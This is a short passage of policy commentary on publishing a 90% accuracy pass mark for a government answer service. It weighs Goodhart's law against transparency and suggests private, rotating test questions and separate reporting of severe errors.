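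The main argument against publishing a pass mark is Goodhart's law. A team with a public target of 90% might concentrate on the easiest questions, or stop improving once it reached the target. People might also read the figure as a promise about their own question. Keeping the test questions private, changing them regularly and reporting severe errors separately would deal with much of the first problem. The second already exists, because GDS has published the 90% figure. Users still don't have a figure for how often an answer would cost them money, or a statement of how often the government thinks that is acceptable.
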